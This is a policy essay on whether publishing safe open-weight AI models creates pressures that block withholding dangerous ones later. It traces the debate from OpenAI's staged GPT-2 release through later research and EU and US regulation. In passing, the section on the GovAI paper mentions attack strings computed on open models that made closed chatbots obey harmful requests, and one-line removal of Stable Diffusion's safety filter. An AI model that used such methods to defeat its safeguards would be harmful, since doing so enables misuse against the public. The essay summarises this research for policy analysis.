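# Does releasing safe open-weight models set precedents that block withholding later ones?

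## The argument and its first test: GPT-2 in 2019

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. These parameters, called weights, are the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can monitor how they use it and cut off their access. Meta and DeepSeek have published weights, while Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private. Researchers, companies and governments have argued for years about whether publishing weights is wise, and part of that argument concerns models that even critics accept as safe. These critics worry that publishing harmless models today may set a precedent that leaves nobody able to withhold a harmful one later.

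The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes seven levels of access to models, from no outside access, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to full publication of weights, data and code. Most models that people call "open source" don't reach the last level. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with a restrictive licence and without their training code.

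A developer has to make the right decision before releasing a model's weights, because nobody can undo their publication. A hosting site can take a model down, which stops casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can run it or upload it elsewhere. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge reported that users had already downloaded one model, GPT-4chan, over a thousand times when a researcher urged its host, Hugging Face, to remove the weights altogether. Safeguards don't reliably survive release either. A model refuses harmful requests largely because its developer trained it to, and Bengio and colleagues explain that further training on harmful examples can reverse that. The provider of a closed model can fix it for all users at once, but the publisher of an open-weight model can only offer a corrected version and hope that people switch.

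### The precedent objection

The precedent objection is the claim that releasing safe open-weight models now makes it harder to withhold or restrict dangerous ones later. Written out as an argument, it runs:

1. The open-weight models that developers publish today are safe enough to publish.
2. Some later model will be dangerous enough that its weights ought to stay private, and since nobody can recall weights, someone will have to stop that release beforehand.
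3. Each safe release adds to the expectations, commercial dependence, political alliances and tolerance of risk that favour the next release.
4. When the dangerous model arrives, these pressures will make it much harder, perhaps infeasible, to stop its release.
5. Losing that option does more harm than today's safe releases do good, and no cheaper measure would preserve it.

Conclusion: developers should hold back, or at least limit, even safe open-weight models now.

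Most of the dispute is about whether the pressures are real and whether they would hold when it mattered. The conclusion also depends on the last premise, which usually goes unstated. Someone could accept that releases build pressure and still think free models are worth having, perhaps for small languages or for hospitals that must keep patient data on their own machines. Someone could also prefer a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, above which a developer withholds a model or gives it special protection.

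The pressures come from four mechanisms, the simplest of which is expectation. If a café gives free refills for a year and then starts charging, customers feel they have lost something they were owed. In *Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, Shevlane calls open sharing "routine and expected" in the field, so a laboratory that holds back is expected to explain why.

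Businesses also come to depend on free models, which gives them a reason to oppose withholding later ones. Some developers give models away to create this dependence. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) calls the practice "strategic market openness" and gives the example of Google, whose openness brought customers to its AI servers. However, a firm that has downloaded a model keeps it even if the developer withholds the next one. The firm would lose only upgrades, so it has less reason to object than if it lost the model it already uses.

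Political coalitions can also make a policy hard to reverse. Homeowners who deduct mortgage interest from their taxes will lobby to keep the deduction, and legislators learn to leave it alone. Open models have beneficiaries too. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reports that enterprises have widely adopted them and that governments treat openness as a strategic priority, as the White House did in its 2025 AI plan.

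The last mechanism is a shifting baseline. Each release raises the level of risk against which people judge the next. Parents who let bedtime slip ten minutes a night, comparing each night only with the one before, end up with a child awake at eleven. The equivalent in AI is a reviewer who looks only at marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible.

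The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a version of this objection in 2017, before the models it now concerns existed. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, he wrote that openness in the near term could create "lock-in", either because a cultural norm becomes established or because particular developers make commitments that they cannot easily back out of. He was thinking more of source code and scientific publication than of weights, and he thought lock-in could also do some good, because developers who expect to share the benefits whoever wins have less reason to race. He also gave the natural reply, that a project can start open and close when the critical time comes, but pointed out that its early openness is then not a credible promise to share advanced AI. That is a problem for anyone who values open release as a guard against monopoly, because openness can't serve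 that purpose if developers can easily abandon it. In a note, Bostrom added that if moving from closed to open is easier than moving back, a project that starts open gives up a valuable option.

Bostrom's lock-in argument is mostly about developers. The modern objection also covers governments, and evidence that a precedent binds one group is poor evidence that it binds the other.

Strong evidence for the objection would be a developer that had released earlier models, judged its new one dangerous, and published it anyway because its users expected it. A company with a record of open releases that closed a later model with little harm to itself would count against the objection. It would count less if the company closed the model to make money, since a company may resist pressure for the sake of profit when it would not for the sake of caution. Among other developers, the evidence would be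 rivals who justify their own releases by pointing to earlier ones, or who lose staff and customers for staying closed. If companies keep making different choices for years, the precedent is weak. For governments, a bill to restrict weights that fails because users of earlier models organise against it would support the objection, and a restriction that passes despite their protests would count against it. Bills fail for many reasons, so who lobbied and what they said is better evidence than the vote.

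### OpenAI withholds GPT-2

In the first public test of the argument, the precedent came from withholding a model instead of releasing one. OpenAI initially withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, though it was doubtful that the model was dangerous, partly in the hope of making it easier to withhold later models.

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said that it would withhold the weights, the training data and the training code, and publish only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full model for misleading news, impersonation, spam and phishing. It also gave a reason that did not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous, arguing that the field would eventually have to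 settle its publication norms, as biotechnology and computer security had tried to do. OpenAI called the decision "an experiment" and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that others could reproduce the work, but thought that a delay would limit how many did so at first and give everyone time to talk.

In May the company named its method "staged release", which meant publishing a model in steps, from smaller or restricted versions to the full one, while watching for misuse. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month and one with 774 million in August, while selected research partners studied the larger models.

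Critics also worried about precedent. The EFF, a digital rights group, objected that a respected laboratory's unilateral decision endangered the norm of open publication in language research. *OpenAI's GPT-2* (Lowe, 2019) discussed the widespread accusation that the company was seeking publicity. The online magazine The Gradient published one essay urging full release and another, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, defending the company.

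For a few months, other laboratories followed OpenAI's example. OpenAI reported in August 2019 that Hugging Face had declined to release a large model, and that the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had held back the larger versions of Grover, a similar text generator. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its system and described it as equal in size to what others had already made public. Because that limit was based on the latest public release, it could loosen with each new one. By August, OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-sized copy.

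### Leahy's copy

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, tried to replicate GPT-2 that spring by training his own model of 1.5 billion parameters. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimated that the work took about 200 hours and cost 600 to 800 euros. Google gave him the main computing power free through a research programme. He wrote that he would publish the weights on 1 July unless someone showed him a convincing reason not to.

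Leahy defended the plan in a long essay on 6 June 2019, then dropped the plan on 13 June in a post called *The Hacker Learns to Trust*. An hour's conversation with three OpenAI staff had not convinced him. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, then persuaded him with an argument that had little to do with GPT-2. Shlegeris argued that somebody will someday build something truly dangerous, and that researchers need commonly accepted safety norms before that happens. Leahy concluded that people who delay a release out of caution should not have to fear ridicule, even when their fears turn out to be wrong.

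By then Leahy also knew that his copy was poor. *Addendum* compares the two models on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better. GPT-2 scored 18.67 on the WikiText2 test set and his model scored 43.79. On LAMBADA, another test set, the scores were 8.63 and 109.47. He doubted that his model was as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had already published. He still withheld it, because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better one and because releasing it would undercut his message. He described the decision as mostly symbolic, which seems right. He had no customers, investors or competitors to consider, so his restraint is weak evidence of how a company would behave under pressure.

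Even students did not follow the norm. That August, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published *OpenGPT-2*, along with the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter replication from Brown University. Two master's students with no experience in language modelling had built the model using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. *OpenGPT-2* argued that withholding achieved little because so many people could do the same, and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text. Cohen later told MIT Technology Review that withholding slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

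Leahy became a principal of EleutherAI, a group that trains and publishes open language models. By July 2021 he was discussing his new model, GPT-J, which had four times as many parameters as GPT-2, on The Jim Rutt Show's *Currents 038* (2021). This doesn't quite contradict his earlier position, which was a case for delay while people weigh the risks. But the 2019 gesture did not lead him to make a habit of withholding models.

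### The full release and the false alarm

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November 2019, nine months after announcing it. It said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and that other developers had released larger models since August. It also cited a Cornell University survey in which readers rated the credibility of the model's text out of ten. The full model scored 6.91, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07. The small gain over the 774-million version made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. Measured against the version published in May, the gain was more than four times as large, so the baseline for comparison had shifted within a programme designed for caution. The full model may have added little, but OpenAI released it knowing that another partner had tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, and that its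 own detector, which was about 95 per cent accurate, was not reliable enough to use alone.

To many people the episode looked like a false alarm, and the criticism that followed applies to the whole strategy of practising restraint early. If a developer warns the public about a model and little happens, people take the next warning less seriously, even though that one may be justified. A defender can answer that OpenAI was running something like a fire drill and had said that it was unsure. But a drill works only if people know it is one, and OpenAI presented GPT-2 as both a hazard and a rehearsal. The Gradient noted at the time that the press wrote about research "too dangerous to release".

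Jack Clark, who helped make the decision at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, conceded much of this in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list did come about, but mostly much later, with far better systems, and with milder effects than he had expected. OpenAI had tested how convincing fake news articles were, for instance, but had run no comparable experiment on impersonation, and he thought this gap made its warnings harder to trust.

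He also suspected that withholding had backfired by making more people want to prove OpenAI wrong, and that a plain release would have led to fewer copies. His examples are Salesforce's CTRL, OpenGPT-2 and Grover. Grover is a poor fit because its makers at first held back the larger versions. OpenGPT-2, the Brown replication, fits better. Its subtitle is "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too".

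Clark's point about cost is stronger. He estimated that training GPT-2 cost roughly $50,000 in 2019 and $250 in 2024, and concluded that nobody can control a technology whose cost falls so fast. The cost has kept falling. Willison (2026) quotes the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who could match GPT-2 for about $73 in January 2026, compared with about $43,000 originally. These figures show that withholding a model cannot permanently stop others from building an equivalent, but they are a weaker objection to withholding as a way to gain time, which is all OpenAI had claimed for it.

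By 2024 Clark feared the opposite kind of lock-in. He wrote that policy is a ratchet, and that whatever power people give governments today becomes the minimum those governments will have tomorrow. Anyone who takes the precedent objection seriously has some reason to take this concern seriously too, since both arguments depend on the claim that early choices are hard to reverse.

No general norm of withholding followed, and other developers kept publishing larger models regardless of what OpenAI did. OpenAI released no further large language model with open weights until August 2025, so publishing GPT-2 in full did not oblige it to publish the successors. That counts against the idea that a release binds the developer that makes it, but only partly, because OpenAI sold access to those successors and had a commercial reason to keep them closed. The evidence for the expectations mechanism is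 the hostility of 2019. Years of open releases had made openness the default, and OpenAI drew ridicule for departing from it for nine months. Governments played little part. OpenAI had asked them only to monitor the spread and capabilities of AI systems, a request that Clark still stood by five years later.

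## The GovAI paper of 2023 and the replies of open-weight advocates

In 2023 Meta tried to limit its first LLaMA language models to approved researchers, but the weights leaked within about a week. That July it published the weights of the next family, Llama 2. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their best models closed. Many researchers from open-source software and academic science objected, because they wanted AI companies to follow those fields' strong norms of sharing.

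*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argues that some models likely to appear soon could be dangerous enough for the risks of publishing them to outweigh the benefits, and that developers should not publish those models, "at least not initially". Seger worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. The paper calls a model "open-source" if anyone can download its weights and architecture for free, so it is about open-weight models.

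### Why a model is unlike a program

People who favour open models often point to open-source software such as Linux, where publishing the code has tended to help defenders more than attackers. Seger and colleagues explain this using five factors from earlier work by Shevlane and Dafoe: whether attackers and defenders would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, how many people will help look for fixes, whether good fixes exist, and how easily those fixes spread. These factors favour publication for ordinary software bugs, because attackers would probably have found the bug anyway, a patch usually fixes it completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch.

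A flaw in a model is harder to deal with. Researchers understand little about how advanced models work internally, so they struggle to find the cause, and their fixes tend to be partial. Some users will also choose to keep the faulty version because safety updates often remove capabilities.

Attackers, meanwhile, gain a lot from having the weights and code. Anyone could disable the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by deleting one line of code. Access to one open model can also help attackers find weaknesses in other models. Researchers used Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 to compute strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Many people who could never have built a model can also afford to misuse it. Seger and colleagues estimate that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million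 and $3.4 million to train, but that running it costs at most six cents for a 750-word prompt.

Seger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative, since the balance varies with the model and its use, and defences may improve.

### The alternatives and the recommendations

Seger and colleagues then suggest safer ways to get the benefits of openness. Developers could open a model to outside scrutiny by giving auditors privileged access and paying the public to report failures. They could support research through special interfaces, or by letting vetted groups download the weights. To share control over AI more widely, companies could put big decisions to citizens' assemblies, and governments could regulate. The paper also recommends staged release behind an interface. If a developer has to keep adding safeguards between stages, that strongly suggests people would misuse the published weights,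 because they could remove the safeguards.

The paper acknowledges that these substitutes are imperfect. Research into a model's internal workings needs almost complete access. A company that picks its own auditors may pick friendly ones, and copies given to vetted groups can leak.

The paper ends with five recommendations:

1. Some highly capable models will be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and developers and governments should accept this.
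2. Developers should assess the risks rigorously before deciding, including what other people could turn the model into by training it further.
3. Developers should consider alternatives that offer some of the same benefits at less risk.
4. Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should agree on detailed standards for when to release which parts of a model.
5. Governments should oversee open models and enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough.

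Seger and colleagues thus accept the starting point of the precedent objection. They state in a footnote that they do not claim existing models are already too risky, and they expect some later ones to be. But they never make the objection itself, that publishing the safe models makes the dangerous ones harder to withhold. The norms they discuss are those that AI researchers inherited from software and academia, and they do not suggest that each new model release strengthens those norms.

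The advice of Seger and colleagues also counts against the precedent objection. They consider sharing models valuable in most cases and want developers to decide each case using a risk assessment and agreed standards. That works only if a developer can still withhold its next model after publishing its last one, which the objection denies. They doubt that developers will hold back voluntarily, and so want governments involved, but they attribute the problem to weak incentives.

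### Judging each model by what it adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) gave the most detailed reply to warnings like these in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The group included academics and staff of Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which all publish or host open models. They argued that the right measure is marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what existing sources already pose. For example, a model that describes a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if Wikipedia describes it too.

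Their framework has six steps. An assessor names the threat and the likely attacker, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the defences that exist without them. The assessor then presents the evidence that open models add risk, estimates how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed seven earlier studies of misuse against this framework and found six incomplete. One of the six was Seger and colleagues' treatment of cyberattacks, in which Kapoor and colleagues found no evidence of marginal risk. They stressed that incomplete studies are not necessarily flawed, but cannot by themselves show that open models make society less safe.

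"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) rated the marginal risk of open models as low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. It rated the marginal risk as considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Users can tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and many such models run on a laptop or a phone, so nobody can contain them.

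Kapoor and colleagues were answering claims about misuse and did not discuss precedent, but their approach suggests an answer to the precedent objection. A developer can publish a harmless model if it adds little risk, and still refuse to publish a later one that adds a great deal. This assumes that the developer or government is free to act on the assessment. According to the precedent objection, customers, allies and habit will have taken that freedom away, and measuring risk more accurately would not restore it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is not a complete guide to release decisions, because it does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

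Some of their 2024 findings are also out of date. Their low estimate for cyberattacks assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. In a master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) notes that Anthropic has since kept its Mythos model from the public because of its cyber abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The framework is still useful, but applying it today would give less reassuring answers.

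### Power and the burden of proof

Other advocates worry about the best models staying closed. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, warns of "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies rent essential tools from a few companies and cannot inspect or adapt them. Kapoor and colleagues add that the developer of a closed model alone decides what the model may do, while users of an open one can change its behaviour.

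This counts against the last premise of the precedent objection, that losing the option to withhold a model would do more harm than safe releases do good. If open models prevent a dangerous concentration of power, then withholding safe ones gives up a large benefit, even when releasing them sets a binding precedent.

How much power open models spread is uncertain, though. Seger and colleagues point out that a company can gain influence by publishing a model. Outsiders improve it for free, the company builds the improvements into its own products, and it can hire people who already know its tools. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will do much to reduce concentration in the markets for chips and computing power.

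The AI Frontiers commentator also wants a high burden of proof, under which governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only when confident evidence shows an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures would not reduce. The precedent objection fails under this rule because it would restrict models that everyone agrees are safe. But evidence about AI risks emerges slowly, as Bengio and colleagues note, so the proof may arrive after a model's weights have been published and cannot be recalled. The commentator partly addresses this problem by accepting that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations before release.

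The same commentator also worries that precedents could work against releasing weights. Courts and agencies have little to guide them on what counts as reasonable care, and the commentator complains that the customs now forming come mainly from closed developers. A publisher of weights could then look careless just because it can't monitor its users. The commentator doesn't go as far as claiming that restrictions are hard to lift once they exist. The closest support for that claim is Clark's remark that policy is a ratchet and Bengio and colleagues' warning that governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work.

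### Five acceptable releases

Another problem with marginal risk is that the baseline shifts with each release. In the town with ten shops selling crowbars, the owner of the eleventh can truthfully say that it adds almost nothing to the risk, but the owners of the ninth and tenth could have said the same when they opened.

Suppose a government puts the yearly chance of a serious AI-assisted attack at 1 per cent before anyone publishes an open-weight model, and decides to tolerate no more than 2 per cent. Its reviewers approve any model that adds 0.3 percentage points or less to the risk at the time. These invented figures show what happens as five models arrive in turn:

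| Release | Risk added (percentage points) | Total yearly risk | Adds 0.3 or less? | Total within 2 per cent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1.00% | – | Yes |
| First | 0.20 | 1.20% | Yes | Yes |
| Second | 0.25 | 1.45% | Yes | Yes |
| Third | 0.20 | 1.65% | Yes | Yes |
| Fourth | 0.25 | 1.90% | Yes | Yes |
| Fifth | 0.20 | 2.10% | Yes | No |

The reviewers approve all five, and the total passes the limit although no single release looks alarming. Even a reviewer who notices this at the fifth release has a weak case for refusing, because refusal would prevent only 0.20 points of risk. The first four models account for the other 0.90, and nobody can withdraw them. Earlier releases therefore make the next refusal look pointless, even to a reviewer who faces no pressure from customers or lobbyists.

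The risks from successive models don't simply add up. A model that only duplicates an earlier one may add no risk, and better defences can lower the total risk. But the reviewers would know this only if they tracked the total.

Kapoor and colleagues' framework can avoid this result. Its second and third steps describe risks and defences "absent open foundation models", a baseline that no open release can change. The problem arises when assessors instead compare a new model with the latest open one, which Kapoor and colleagues' broader definition of marginal risk allows.

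The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that small increases in risk can compound into a large one even if each seems acceptable, which it called the "boiling frog" problem. It recommended that companies or regulators set a stable level of tolerable risk before measuring how much each release adds. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues repeat the warning and also say that marginal risk is hard to estimate because a model's effects depend on how people use it after release.

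### OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI faced this choice of baseline in August 2025, when it published gpt-oss-120b, one of its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, it trained versions of the model to perform harmful tasks, as an attacker might, and measured their capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI found these versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability.

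By Zhang's account, OpenAI also compared gpt-oss-120b with other models, including on a test of troubleshooting and the practical know-how that biologists pick up in the laboratory. On that test, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models. Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, scored about the same. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that the release could add new biological capabilities.

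The threshold result did not depend on what other companies had published, but the comparison with open models did. If DeepSeek and Moonshot had kept their models private, OpenAI's model would have looked like a much bigger step. AI21 Labs had reasoned similarly in 2019, when it matched its release to the largest GPT-2 model then public.

So one developer's releases can help another justify its own, and the next company can now compare its model with gpt-oss-120b too. This is weaker evidence that the earlier releases determined OpenAI's decision, because the model also passed the threshold test and OpenAI might well have published it even without Chinese rivals to cite.

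### Thresholds that stay put

Under a fixed capability threshold, an assessor would ask whether a model can do some specified dangerous thing, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen, rather than compare it with earlier models. If it can, the developer withholds it, even if last year's model could nearly do the same. This deals with a series of models that each improve a little, but harm that builds up from many weaker models would still need a limit on the total, like the 2 per cent in the example.

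Many companies have adopted thresholds of this kind since the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Their policies specify what they will do if a model reaches a given level of ability, and nearly all cover cyberattacks as well as biological and chemical weapons. Zhang doubts whether the promises would hold under pressure. Companies set their own thresholds and can change them. Someone also has to determine whether a model has reached a threshold. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

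Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models, has helped to write such rules for itself and other developers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure it drew up with Concordia AI, a safety organisation. Developers would suspend the release of any model that crosses a "red line", an outcome defined in advance as unacceptable. They would use a lower threshold than for closed models, and judge a model by what a well-equipped attacker could turn it into. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then more widely through an interface, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

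Practices like this could weaken the precedent objection. If a company publishes only models that pass its tests, customers learn to expect only those, and withholding a model that fails would not break any promise. But GLM-5.3 was eventually published in full, as GPT-2 was. Until a developer of open-weight models withholds the weights of a model that failed its tests, outsiders can't tell whether those tests can stop a release or only delay it.

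Developers may also be able to make dangerous models safe enough to publish, which would sacrifice less than withholding harmless ones. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from a model's training data can make the model ten times more resistant to later tampering than adding safeguards after training. But Tse and colleagues caution that a filtered model can still use dangerous information a user gives it.

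Tse and colleagues also recognise that small risks accumulate, and advise developers to review the total periodically. Yet part of their procedure uses a moving baseline, because the amount of testing depends on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them gets the most intensive checks, while one well behind gets lighter checks. As closed models improve, an open model of a given ability would therefore face less scrutiny each year. Only the red lines would stay fixed, and Tse and colleagues want developers to check periodically whether the threshold for release should move as well.

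## Early regulation and the case against an early fight, 2023 to 2025

Developers can change their own thresholds, so it may be up to governments to stop a dangerous release. Many companies and researchers already relied on open-weight models when governments first considered restricting them in 2023. If safe releases make it harder for governments to restrict later models, four decisions from the next two years should show signs of it.

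### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which negotiators agreed on in December 2023, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on those models. Article 53 exempts developers from both requirements if they publish a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence, but they must still respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data.

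The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". Under the Act, any model that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train is presumed to pose such risk. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. The European Commission can also ask a developer to restrict or recall a model, although only closed models can be fully recalled.

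Some defenders of open weights in Brussels already depended on released models. In July 2023, the code-hosting site GitHub joined Hugging Face and EleutherAI in asking for lighter duties. Others were thinking of models they had yet to build. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct, and the French start-up Mistral AI, which had published its first model only in September, lobbied against the binding rules. Closed developers also wanted light regulation. OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself.

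Existing releases probably help explain why the exemption exists, but they did not prevent the EU from limiting it. The limit covered Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, because training it took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers until a year later, as Hamamoto (2026) explains in *The Shockwaves of the AI Diffusion Rule Rollback and H200 China Unlock*. The Act also does not forbid publishing a dangerous model's weights.

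Mistral's early releases did not bind Mistral. In February 2024 it launched Mistral Large, then its strongest model, and kept the weights private.

### The NTIA report

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 asked the Commerce Department to study open weights and recommend a policy. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the department, received 332 public comments. In its request for comments, NTIA wrote that releases from Google, Meta, Mistral and others had already fostered an "ecosystem". Meta and Hugging Face were among those who defended open weights.

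NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) advised against restricting weights for the time being. It recommended that the government gather evidence, compare it with thresholds, and keep the option of restricting some models later. In an example from an appendix, if someone with a specialised master's degree could use a language model to make a weapon from materials sold without restriction, officials would consider restricting either that class of models or the materials.

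Existing releases somewhat influenced this reasoning. NTIA counted only the risk that future models would add beyond that of models already released, which is the shifting baseline again, though it warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to publish another. It also expected limits on access to impose "substantial burdens on the open-weight model ecosystem", and wanted significant evidence of risk before anyone imposed such limits. That burden grows as companies build more products on open models, so a government would need more evidence before acting, which is the role of dependence in the precedent objection.

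In 2024, however, the evidence of danger was weak enough to settle the matter by itself. NTIA found that no model, open or closed, had yet given people more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did.

NTIA acknowledged that the evidence to justify restrictions might appear only after a release. It hoped to use the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it, which it called the "policymaking runway". But it admitted the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order that had commissioned the report. The plan lost its political backing because the administration changed, and open-model users had little to do with the loss.

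### California's SB 1047

California came closer to binding rules. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage, and to be able to shut their models down. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded, so critics called the shutdown rule a ban on open models. Wiener then narrowed the rule to copies under the developer's control. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

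Many opponents had a stake in open models. Meta published them, start-ups funded by the investor Y Combinator built on them, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had put money into Mistral. But OpenAI also opposed the bill, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government, and Google raised objections. Anthropic, another closed developer, cautiously favoured the amended version. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, and so might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. He made no argument about open weights.

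The bill would not have taken away any model the start-ups were using, since even Llama 3.1 405B was trained with well under 10²⁶ operations. Its opponents were defending future releases they expected, which fits the expectations mechanism better than dependence on existing models. Their influence on Newsom is hard to judge because large closed developers also opposed the bill. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that requires large developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. It covers both open and closed models but doesn't stop anyone from publishing weights.

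### The AI Diffusion Rule

Open releases had their clearest legal effect in the AI Diffusion Rule, an export regulation that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips or the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, with exceptions for close allies. Published weights were exempt, however powerful the model.

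BIS knew of no open model above that limit, thought the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and judged that "for now" the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. It listed translation tools that small firms had built on open models among the benefits, so dependence on existing models played some part in the decision. But BIS also described the exemption as consistent with its general practice, since American export controls had largely exempted published technology and software since long before the first language models were released.

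The earlier spread of model weights also limited what BIS could do about closed models. BIS did not control closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models, so controls would have been ineffective.

The rule also tied its control on closed weights to the strongest open model. It excluded any closed model that took fewer operations to train than a developer would need to match the best published model on common benchmarks. In effect, the limit was whichever was higher:

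limit = max(10²⁶ operations, operations needed to match the best open model)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company published a model that would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match. A closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would then no longer need a licence. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* described the scale as floating upwards as models were published.

Most open releases would not have moved the limit. A new open model would have raised it only if it was the strongest yet and matching it took more than 10²⁶ operations. Hamamoto cites a forecast by the research group Epoch AI that open models would pass 10²⁶ operations around January 2026. After that, each record-setting open release could have freed more closed models from export controls without a new policy decision, and exporters could have classified their own models.

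BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model weaker than one they could download. It also wanted to reduce the economic impact on closed developers. The policy gave those developers a reason to welcome their rivals' open releases.

The exemption may also have encouraged publication. BIS (2025) stated in its security guidelines for data centres that nothing in them should prevent a company from intentionally publishing weights. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that developers in countries facing licence requirements could avoid the controls on their weights by publishing them.

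Kharon, a risk-intelligence firm, reported that BIS scrapped the rule 48 hours before companies would have had to comply, calling its requirements burdensome. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that BIS had only announced a plan to rescind the rule, and Hamamoto dates the formal rescission to 19 November 2026. Hamamoto attributes the reversal to the change of administration, complaints from countries such as Saudi Arabia, and critics who thought the rule would damage American leadership in AI. Users of open models had little reason to fight a rule that exempted them, so its repeal is poor evidence for the precedent objection. The floating limit is better evidence, because officials had written a law under which publishing one model could loosen the controls on others.

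### Greenblatt's case against an early fight

Opposing safe releases could be a mistake even if they make later restrictions harder. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a similar argument in 2025 in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*. Anthropic had just said it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. Greenblatt asked what would happen if developers published the weights of models that could help amateurs make bioweapons. Such models are far more dangerous than the safe ones in the precedent objection.

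Greenblatt estimated that these releases would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if only well-protected closed models had the same ability. This figure is an average over possible outcomes, with many years without an attack and a few with a catastrophe. Most of the expected deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He put that added chance at somewhat more than 0.1 per cent a year. Exactly 0.1 per cent would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, and reaching 100,000 would take about 0.33 per cent or a deadlier disease. The estimate is therefore loose, and he calls it quite uncertain.

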